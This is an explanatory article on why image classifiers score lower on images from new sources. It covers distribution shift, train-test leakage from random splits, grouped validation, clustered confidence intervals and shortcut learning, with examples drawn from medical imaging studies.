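# Why image classifiers score well on their own test sets and worse on images from new sources

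## What test accuracy measures and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network turns the pixels of an image into a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. Developers train the network on images already labeled with the correct category, instead of writing rules for telling a dog from a truck. The training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the predictions mostly agree with the labels.

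A classifier that had memorised its training images would score perfectly on them, so developers judge it on other images. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual division of the data into three parts. Developers fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set during training to follow progress and avoid overfitting, and hold back the test set until training is over. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the finished classifier labels correctly.

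People tend to use test accuracy to predict how well a classifier will perform in use. This assumes that the test set resembles the data the classifier will meet elsewhere, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Statisticians state this as the IID assumption, that all images in training, testing and later use are independent draws from one probability distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write it as P_tr(X, Y) = P_te(X, Y), where X is the image, Y is its label, and the two sides are the training and test distributions. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is applied to.

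Developers can give the test set nearly the same distribution as the training set by shuffling one pool of images and splitting it at random, though such a split can also leak information about the test images into training. They can't control the images from a hospital that buys the software a year later.

### The OOD gap

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of held-out images from the training distribution that a classifier labels correctly. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images have the same set of possible labels but come from a different distribution, such as images from a new hospital or camera. The OOD gap is a classifier's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy, in percentage points. A classifier that scores 95% on its own test set and 80% on images from a new camera has an OOD gap of 15 points.

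How much a classifier's score drops on new images depends on the images as much as on the classifier. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with a disease above a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their ResNet101 network, trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reached an average AUROC of 0.913 on held-out NIH images, 0.895 on images from a Spanish hospital, and 0.510 on images from Stanford Hospital. A developer who tested it only on the Spanish images would have concluded that it works well on new sources. Software extracted most of the labels in these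 collections from written reports, so some of the drop may reflect inconsistent labels rather than worse recognition.

The OOD gap compares two results on images that the classifier never saw in training, so it is separate from the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. An experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) shows that the training-test gap can be large without any distribution shift. Liu and He drew three sets of photographs at random from a single collection and trained a network to name the set each photograph belonged to. There was no pattern to find, so the network could only memorise. It reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but its ID accuracy, measured on held-out photographs, was about 67 points lower, at about 33%, which is chance level for three sets.

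Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a different task from measuring OOD accuracy. A detector checks each input and flags it if it looks unlike the training data, so that the system can stop or call in a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) surveys such methods. The classifier may still label a flagged image correctly, and it may mislabel an image that wasn't flagged. Some flagged inputs, such as a bicycle shown to a classifier of dog breeds, have no correct label among the classifier's options, and OOD accuracy can only be measured on images that have one.

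### How precise a test result is

A large test set gives a precise estimate of a classifier's accuracy on images from the same distribution. If the test images are independent draws and the classifier was built without using them, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n images is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 10,000 images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, reached at a = 0.5, so the 95% confidence interval extends just under one point either way at its widest. Using an exact method, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the interval for 10,000 images extends at most one point either way at 95% confidence and at most two points at 99.99%.

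The interval narrows as accuracy rises. A classifier that labels 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly has a 95% interval of roughly 94.6% to 95.4%.

Ten thousand X-rays of 500 patients carry less information than one X-ray each from 10,000 patients, because images of the same person resemble one another. With repeated patients, the formula gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. When developers repeatedly adjust a model after looking at its test score, the score overstates the model's accuracy.

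Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's accuracy on an old test set and its accuracy on a new one into three parts: an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models to the old test set; a distribution gap, which comes from a real difference between the two populations of images; and a generalisation gap, which is the random error from sampling the new test set. The confidence interval covers only random error. A million test images from one hospital would shrink the interval to a tenth of a percentage point, but the result would still measure accuracy only on that hospital's images.

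### Types of distribution shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of images (X) and labels (Y) changes. This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) describes which images occur, and P(Y|X) describes which label goes with a given image. P(Y) describes how common each label is, and P(X|Y) describes what the images in each category look like.

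Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. The survey on OOD detection gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of them. A drawn dog is still a dog, so the correct labelling rule is unchanged, but the classifier was not trained on drawings.

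Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Zech and colleagues gathered chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The share labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in an Indiana network. These hospitals differ in other ways too, but prevalence alone can change accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of pneumonia images and 95% of all others, wherever it is used. Its accuracy is 0.342 × 80% + 0.658 × 95% = 89.9% at Mount Sinai and 94.8% at the NIH. A developer who trained it at Mount Sinai would record an OOD gap of about minus 5 points at the NIH, although the classifier is no better at recognising either category there.

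Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same image would receive a different label at the new source. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which hospitals follow different annotation policies or grading scales, or in which trainees label the images in one country and senior radiologists label them in another. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the hardest case, because reweighting and similar corrections rely on some part of the process staying stable. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without further assumptions and suggest that part of the data may need relabelling. The problem may be common. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) present evidence that X-ray models fail across datasets because of shifts in the labels rather than the images, and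 if so, image processing will not fix the failures.

In subpopulation shift, the training data already contain every group, and only the proportions change. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated this with medical images. One simulation started with images of adequate, good and excellent quality and kept only the adequate ones, and another kept only patients who also had other illnesses. Performance dropped considerably in both. A small group has little effect on overall test accuracy, so a classifier can score well overall while doing poorly on that group. This is why, as Yu and colleagues note, benchmarks for subpopulation shift focus on the worst-performing group.

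In practice, a change of source usually combines several types of shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Patients were also younger at Emory than at Duke, and older in the third dataset. Because these changes occur together, a single OOD accuracy is not enough to identify which one lowered performance.

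### A mathematical limit on the gap

Theory offers one guarantee that holds for every type of shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, state it in this form:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here f is the classifier, D is the training distribution, D′ is the new one, and d is a distance between them, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities.

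Let A be the set of image–label pairs that f gets right. The accuracy of f on D is the probability of A under D, and its accuracy on D′ is the probability of A under D′. The probabilities of any set under D and D′ differ by at most the total variation distance between them, so the two accuracies do too.

A wildlife camera, for example, might produce images that show either a deer or an empty scene, in equal numbers. In the training distribution, 90% of the images are taken during the day and 10% at night. The new distribution differs only in that half are taken during the day and half at night.

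| Kind of image | Share in D | Share in D′ | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, day | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Empty, day | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Deer, night | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Empty, night | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.80, so the distance is half that, or 0.40. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of daytime images and 60% of night images. Its ID accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%, and its OOD accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%. The gap is 15.2 points, well below the limit of 40. A classifier that was right on every daytime image and wrong on every night image would fall from 90% to 50%, which is exactly the limit.

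The example works because the same four kinds of image occur in both distributions. Photographs from two real sources hardly overlap in this way, which can be checked by training a second network to name the source of each image. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if such a network makes errors at rate e on an equal mix of two sources, the distance between the sources is at least 1 − 2e. Zech and colleagues trained a network that named the correct hospital system for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The distance is therefore about 0.999 or more, so the bound allows accuracy to change by 99.9 points between the two. The measured change was much milder, with the AUROC of their pneumonia model falling from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

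Total variation distance is so large because it counts every difference between the images, including those that don't affect the label. Liu and He trained a network to tell three large collections of web photographs apart with 84.7% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this success to image resolution. They trained networks only on the faint distortions that resizing leaves in a picture, which don't affect its label, and these networks identified the right collection for 88% to 89% of images. When they grouped the images by content, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, against 33% for chance.

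Theorists have looked for smaller distances. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the HΔH-divergence, which counts only differences that matter to the kind of classifier in use. For suitably limited kinds of classifier, developers can estimate it from unlabelled images. The resulting bound has an extra term for how well any single classifier could do on both distributions at once, and that term depends on the labels at the new source. The bound also becomes loose whenever a classifier can easily tell the two sources apart, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) instead measure how far images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which remains well defined even when the two do not overlap. Their method needs labelled data from both sources, and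 a developer who has labelled images from the new source can measure OOD accuracy directly.

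## How random splits put the same source in training and test

A classifier's accuracy on its own test set can be too high because of how developers split the images. Most collections hold several images of each subject. A microscope slide yields dozens of pictures of single cells, a brain scan yields a stack of slices, and a video yields thousands of frames. Dataset builders save each picture as a separate file, so the files look like independent examples.

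A random split assigns each file to the training or test set regardless of its source. In a dataset of cell images, this puts cells from the same slide in both sets, and they share the slide's stain, lighting and focus. The network can then label the test cells correctly because they resemble the training cells, even if it has learned little about disease. A grouped split prevents this by assigning all files from a source to the same set, so that no slide, patient or video appears in both.

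### The chance of a sibling in training

Images from the same source are siblings. Suppose a source has k images, and each goes to the test set with probability q, independently of the others. An image in the test set has k − 1 siblings, and the probability that all of them are in the test set too is q^(k−1). In every other case at least one sibling is in the training set, so

P(sibling in training) = 1 − q^(k−1)

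Developers often put a fifth of the images in the test set, so q = 0.2. With two images per source (k = 2), a test image has an 80% chance of sharing its source with a training image. With k = 4, the probability is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. With k = 29, it is 1 − 0.2²⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ below 1. The number of sources does not appear in the formula, so adding patients to a dataset does not reduce the overlap.

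*When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to audit four public collections of cervical cell images, the kind that laboratories screen for early signs of cancer. It defined the source in each collection as the deepest unit that the publishers had identified.

| Collection | Source | Images | Sources | Test images with a training sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
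| SIPaKMeD | Microscope field | 4,049 | 966 | 92.6% |
| Cx22 | Source image | 1,320 | 514 | 85.2% |
| CRIC | Slide | 11,534 | 400 | 99.97% |
| Herlev | Single cell | 917 | 917 | 0% |

SIPaKMeD averages about four cells per field, but its figure is below 99.2% because some fields contain only one or two cells.

Retinal scans show the same overlap. In the collection that *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) examines, splitting by image leaves 76% to 78% of test images sharing a patient with a training image. In *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, Varga (2026) criticised the evaluation of a system that reads rescue gestures from drone video. Its developers filmed six people, randomly assigned 90% of the frames to training and 10% to testing, and reported over 99% accuracy. If each person supplied about a sixth of the frames, the test set was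 too small to hold all of anyone's frames, so everyone in it also appeared in the training set. Varga did not retrain the system, so it is unknown how much this overlap inflated the accuracy.

A dataset's official split can have the same fault. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Regmi and Jha (2026) found that seven videos in Kvasir-Capsule, a collection of frames from swallowable cameras, had frames in both the official training set and the official test set. These videos supplied about 22% of the test frames. Putting the earlier frames of a video in training and the later ones in the test set does not solve the problem. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested such a split on a related task, separating the colour of surfaces from the light that falls on them. The split by time gave higher scores than a split by scene, because characters, materials and lighting persist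 through a scene.

### When shared sources count as leakage

Leakage means that information about the test images reaches the model in training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the word more broadly and list eight types. Four come from failing to separate training and test data properly: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features on both together, and leaving duplicates in the data. A fifth is using features the model should not have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the last three, the test set does not represent the cases the researchers make claims about, because it contains data from before the training period, shares people or objects with the training set, or comes from a biased sample.

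A random split can produce two of these types of leakage, duplicates and dependence. Kapoor and Narayanan count shared sources as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. A photo app that sorts new pictures of a family's own pets will be used on the same animals again, so a random split suits it. A cancer screening system will be used on new patients, so its developers need a grouped split.

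Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of such cases, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts are a lower bound on documented errors and don't give the share of all papers with leakage.

### Measuring the inflation by retraining

In a preregistered study in November 2026, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much shared sources raise a score by training the same networks under random and grouped splits. They fixed their splits and analysis before training the first model. On SIPaKMeD, they trained twelve network designs with twenty random seeds each. Average accuracy was 96.18% under grouped splits and 97.14% under random splits, a difference of 0.97 points (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.39). This difference is small in points,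 but it made the error rate about a quarter lower under random splits. On CRIC, with six designs and ten seeds each, average accuracy was 78.40% under grouped splits and 90.48% under random splits, a difference of 12.08 points (11.16 to 12.99).

A lower score under a grouped split does not by itself prove leakage, because the network might do better under a random split by training on more varied data. A random split puts at least one image from nearly every source in the training set, while a grouped split withholds some sources completely. For SIPaKMeD, the random training set therefore contains 18% more distinct fields than a grouped training set of the same size.

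Ghosh and colleagues separated the two explanations with a factorial experiment on SIPaKMeD, which varied leakage and diversity independently:

1. They chose a test set of about 527 cells, taking half the cells from each of a random selection of fields.
2. They built "clean" training sets of 1,100 cells from other fields only.
3. They built "leak" training sets of the same size and with the same number of fields, but replaced some fields with the remaining cells from the test fields.
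4. They made both kinds at two levels of diversity, 504 fields and 720 fields.

Adding the siblings raised accuracy on the same test cells by 1.73 points (0.95 to 2.51). Adding 43% more fields without siblings changed it by 0.00 points (−0.65 to 0.64). This suggests that leakage, rather than diversity, explains the inflation on SIPaKMeD. The training sets were about a third of the normal size, so the effect of leakage in the full comparison may differ from 1.73 points.

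Ghosh and colleagues did not run the factorial on CRIC, so the cause of its 12-point gap is less certain. With training set size controlled, the gap was still 12.11 points. Unlike SIPaKMeD, where every field contains a single class of cell, a CRIC slide contains about 29 cells of mixed classes. The results point against the network having learned the most common class on each slide and guessed it for the slide's other cells. When the network had trained on cells from a slide, its predictions for that slide's rarer cells moved away from the majority class.

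### Why probes and heat maps miss the leak

Developers might try to detect leakage in a finished model, without retraining it, by using a probe. This is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal features, in this case the field a cell came from. The images do contain this information. A network that Ghosh and colleagues trained to identify the field picked the right one of 424 for 25.7% of held-out cells, about 100 times the chance rate.

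The classifiers, however, did not appear to depend on the information a probe could recover. Ghosh and colleagues erased 82% of the field identity that a linear probe could recover above its floor, but the inflation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 points. A developer who relied on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the erasure had nearly removed the problem.

Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction, also failed to distinguish the leak models from the clean models. In both, 21.8% of the influence fell outside the cell. Blanking out the backgrounds in training and testing did not remove the leak. The advantage did not depend on overlapping pictures either, because it was about as large for test cells that shared no pixels with any training cell (1.68 points) as for those that did (1.78 points).

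One intervention did reduce the advantage, from 1.72 to 0.46 points. The researchers matched each test cell's colour statistics to those of an unseen field of the same class. This result suggests that the networks used some aspect of each field's appearance, but doesn't show which one. The method needs the correct label of each test cell, so developers can't use it as a routine correction.

### Why the inflation varies between models

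*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (Jahan, Esha and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on photographs of rubbish. Its dataset, BanglaWaste-23, has 4,160 images of 172 objects in 23 classes and records which object each image shows. A random split put images of 155 of the 172 objects in both the training and test sets. The study scored models by macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions for a class that are right) with recall (the share of the class's images that the model finds) and averages the result over classes.

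| Model | Random split | Unseen objects | Inflation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| MobileViTv2, pretrained | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100.0% | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.9% | 81.4% | 15.4 |
| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.2% | 79.5% | 18.7 |

Pretrained networks start from weights learned on another dataset, here the large photograph collection ImageNet. The two versions of MobileNetV3-L have the same design, so their results differ because of pretraining (and the longer training schedule used for the version trained from scratch). Jahan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to training from scratch on only five to ten objects per class. A network with no earlier training has to learn what a syringe looks like from those few objects, and the marks on those particular syringes predict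 the training labels as well as the general shape does. A pretrained network already has features for many shapes and textures. This difference barely showed on the random split, where the two versions were within 1.8 points of each other, compared with 18.4 points apart on unseen objects.

The inflation for pretrained networks was small partly because their scores had little room to rise. A model that scores 98.8% on unseen objects can gain at most 1.2 points. The networks in the cytology study were all pretrained on ImageNet too, but their scores rose by 12 points on the harder CRIC task. Pretraining can also cause a separate form of leakage if the pretraining data was collected from the web and already contains the test images.

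Random splits can inflate scores even when a network's features cannot adapt to the patients. Albzour showed this in a small ablation in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (June 2026), using a leukaemia dataset of 10,661 blood cell images from 73 people. A pretrained network with fixed weights turned each image into a list of features, and two simpler classifiers learned from these lists. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 under a random split, compared with 0.880 when each person's images were all in either training or test. The other fell from 0.916 to 0.878. Albzour expects a larger gap in networks that can adjust all their weights, but did not test this.

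Sharing a source between training and test can raise a score even when each source has only two images. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured this with photographs of people's left and right eyes in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*. Having a person's other eye in the training set raised the average AUROC by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also cite much larger effects from earlier work. In brain-scan experiments, for example, randomly splitting slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%, so no single correction factor would fit all of these cases.

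### Removing contaminated images without retraining

In one study of brain-tumour MRI, overlap between the training and test sets did not appear to inflate scores. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 460 of the 1,600 official test images (28.8%) in a widely used public collection had a near-identical twin in the training set. They trained nine networks on the official training set and scored each with and without those 460 images. Without them, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) rose by 0.9 points on average, and it barely changed for the networks that scored above 90%.

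This procedure filters the test set but leaves the trained model as it was. For ordinary accuracy, its effect is easy to write down. If a share p of the test images has twins in training, and the model scores a_L on those images and a_C on the rest, then

score before filtering − score after filtering = p(a_L − a_C)

Removing the test images that have twins in the training set lowers the score only if the model does better on those images than on the rest. Suppose the 28.8% of test images with twins are harder than average, and the model gets 95% of them right but would get only 85% right without their twins in training. If it also gets 95% of the other images right, removing the images with twins leaves the score at 95%, even though the twins raised it by 0.288 × 10 = 2.9 points.

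Vangala and colleagues recognise this problem and list three possible reasons for the stable score: the duplicated images may be no easier than the rest, the networks may not have memorised individual images in twelve rounds of training, or the task may be so easy that memorising adds nothing. They tried to measure the difficulty of the duplicated images with two models that had not trained on any of the collections. Those images were easier by 3.5 points for one model and harder by 10.1 for the other, so the test was inconclusive. They also argue against memorisation because heat maps looked similar for duplicated and other images. The cytology results weaken that argument, since heat maps there did not distinguish models with a proven leak from models without one.

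Filtering also left images from the same patients in both the training and test sets, because a search for duplicates does not remove different slices of one tumour. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test images to an earlier collection that recorded which patient each image came from, and 95.5% of these came from patients who also had images in the training set.

In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) retrained four networks on that earlier collection, which has 3,064 slices from 233 recorded patients. They found no exact duplicates in it, but balanced accuracy was still 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when slices from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. The two sets of splits had equal numbers of images and the same class counts, but the networks trained on different slices.

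A further experiment kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from different patients. Compared with slices from different patients, slices from the test patients raised balanced accuracy by 5.9 and 0.2 points for one network on two test sets, and by 4.5 and 1.9 points for another. Only the 5.9-point gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The retraining results are good evidence that random splits give higher scores on this collection, but weaker evidence about what the networks learned from the shared patients.

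### Grouped cross-validation

A single grouped split may leave only a few sources in the test set, and the result depends heavily on which ones. Grouped cross-validation uses every source for testing once. Developers divide the sources into several parts called folds, train a model on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been tested. Each image then has one prediction from a model trained without any images from its source.

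The folds also need a reasonable mix of classes. Jahan and colleagues sorted the objects in each class by number of images, largest first, and placed the first five in different folds. They put each remaining object in the fold with the fewest images of that class. As a result, every fold contained all 23 classes. To choose training settings, they held out a separate object from each class, because tuning on images of the training objects would have put the same objects in both training and validation.

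Some collections have too few sources to split by source. In the training part of Kvasir-Capsule, four of the eleven classes that Regmi and Jha used come from a single video each, and a fifth comes from two. They kept these five classes entirely in training, so their grouped validation set covered only six classes. When a class has only one video, training on that video leaves no new video for testing the class, however many frames it has.

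Grouping also depends on correct records of the sources. In the retinal collection, one patient identifier appears under two diagnoses, so a developer who grouped by both diagnosis and patient would split that patient's images into two groups. Ghosh and colleagues could group cells by field or slide but not by patient, so their grouped scores may still be somewhat too high. Many developers don't group at all. Of the 30 waste classification studies that Jahan and colleagues reviewed, 20 split by image, none split by object, and 9 did not describe the split.

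### Confidence intervals by source

Images from the same source also make the usual confidence interval too narrow, because a classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. If each source has k images, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images, where ρ is the correlation in correctness between two images from the same source. With k = 24 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 7.9 times as large, so 4,160 images estimate accuracy about as precisely as 527 independent ones. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, describes treating frames from the same video as independent as a form of pseudo-replication, and uses whole videos as the unit of analysis.

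Developers can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples sources. Jahan and colleagues drew 172 objects at random, with replacement, from the 172 in their dataset, kept all the images of each drawn object, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval. The best model's macro-F1 was 98.8%, with an interval of 94.5% to 99.4%. If 98.8% were an accuracy on 4,160 independent images, the standard formula would give about 98.5% to 99.1%. The bootstrap interval is wider because errors cluster by object. For instance, all eleven pretrained models misclassified one potato peel object, and some resamples include such objects several times.

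Albzour's final test set had 1,867 cell images from only 28 patients. Resampling the patients gave the best network's AUROC an interval of 0.767 to 0.934, which overlapped the interval of every other model, even the weakest. A statistical test that treated the cells as independent had put the chance of so large a difference between the best and weakest models, if they were equally good, at about 2 in 10⁷¹. Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good, since both were tested on the same patients. Li and Oluwadare accounted for this by calculating the difference between two scores on the same patients in each resample. For their ResNet50 network, the inflation of 4.3 points had an interval of 2.4 to 6.7.

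### New objects from the same collection

A grouped split tests a classifier on new objects, patients or videos, but these still come from the same collection. Jahan and colleagues gathered 172 objects in northern Bangladesh and photographed them with four models of phone, 170 of them indoors. They then trained networks on all of these images and tested them on 1,390 photographs from another dataset, which used waste collected from roadsides and dustbins in Dhaka.

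The pretrained networks reached 76% to 83% accuracy on the images from Dhaka, 15 to 22 points below their accuracy on unseen objects from the original collection. The researchers had limited the predictions to the 11 classes that the datasets share, which should have made the task easier. No network correctly classified a single mango peel from Dhaka. For ConvNeXt-T, changing from a random to a grouped split lowered the score by 1.2 points, while moving to the new city lowered it by about 19. The grouped split removed the leakage but did not reveal most of the loss in accuracy. Estimating that loss requires holding out at least a whole site or collection.

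Regmi and Jha found a similar pattern in capsule videos. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. One network scored 0.487 on Kvasir-Capsule videos that were not in its training set and 0.167 on images from a hospital in India, although the second test covered eight classes instead of eleven.

Grouping by patient can also leave a link between source and label. In the brain-tumour collection that Vangala and colleagues audited, the images without tumours came from a different source than most of the images with tumours. A model given only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.959 in distinguishing images with tumours from those without. ResNet-50, given the images themselves, scored 0.967. Resizing and compression leave traces in the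 pixels, so an image classifier could detect source differences without reading the file properties. If developers regrouped this collection by patient, both sources would still appear in the training and test sets, and a network that had learned to tell the sources apart would still score well.

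## How classifiers learn the source of an image instead of its content

Even without leakage, a classifier can score well by recognising the source of each image, as could happen in the brain-tumour collection described above. Such a classifier would fail at a hospital where one scanner produces images both with and without tumours.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the places where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate these images: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).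 All three also work on held-out images with the same layout, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the objects in other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose developers pool X-rays from several hospitals, and half of the images show a disease. Each image has a source cue, such as the style of a marker in the corner, that matches the correct label in 99% of the pooled images. Each also has a medical sign that matches the label in 80% of images at every hospital. Mismatches between one cue and the label are independent of mismatches between the other cue and the label, so the training images divide as follows.

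| Source cue | Medical sign | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% |

The source cue and the medical sign point to different labels in 20.6% of images, and the source cue is right in nearly all of these. A classifier can therefore reach the highest possible accuracy on this distribution, 99%, by using only the source cue. Splitting the images by patient would not lower the score, because the source cue works equally well on new patients from the same hospitals.

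If a new hospital puts the same style of marker on every X-ray, the classifier gives every image the same label and is right half the time if the classes are equally common. Its OOD gap is 49 points. A classifier that used only the medical sign would score 80% in both places. A developer choosing by ID accuracy would pick the first, which is 30 points less accurate at the new hospital.

A source cue that matched the label in only 81% of training images would also lead to 50% accuracy at the new hospital. With two cues, the most accurate ID classifier follows the more reliable one, and the medical sign matches the label only 80% of the time. Several medical signs together can outweigh a source cue. The original source cue gives odds of 99 to 1, and each independent sign gives odds of 4 to 1. Three signs that all contradict the source cue give combined odds of only 64 to 1, but four give 256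 to 1, so the best classifier would then follow the signs.

AUROC can hide the failure. If the classifier outputs exact probabilities for its training distribution, the medical sign still changes them slightly. At a new hospital where every image carries the marker associated with disease, the classifier gives a 99.7% probability of disease to images with the sign and 96.1% to images without it. Both are above 50%, so it labels every patient as ill, but it still ranks images by the sign, so its AUROC is 0.80.

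### Why training favours shortcuts

Training favors cues that reduce errors on the training images, whether or not they work at other hospitals. It therefore favors a marker that is right 99% of the time over a medical sign that is right 80% of the time.

Networks also tend to learn simple cues even when a more complex one is just as accurate. Geirhos and colleagues trace this partly to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, which does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting the weights, also favours simple functions. The network's design matters too. A convolutional network could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues say that collecting more images rarely removes a shortcut,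 because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this preference with images that each contained a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Either the digit or the photograph was enough to identify the class, but telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

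After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled either the digit halves or the photograph halves of the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect, so the networks had learned to use only the digit. Shah and colleagues also built numerical datasets in which the simple cue was less accurate than the complex ones, and networks still relied on the simple cue alone. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not reliably prevent this.

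These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for real images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) treat the idea more rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, far shallower than those used in medical imaging. The conjecture is plausible for X-rays, because a marker or a bright border looks much the same in every image from a hospital, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient.

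### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that neural networks could exploit differences between hospitals. They used 158,323 chest radiographs, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana network. For the NIH and Mount Sinai data, they put all of a patient's images in the same split. They held out all the Indiana images as an external test of pneumonia detection.

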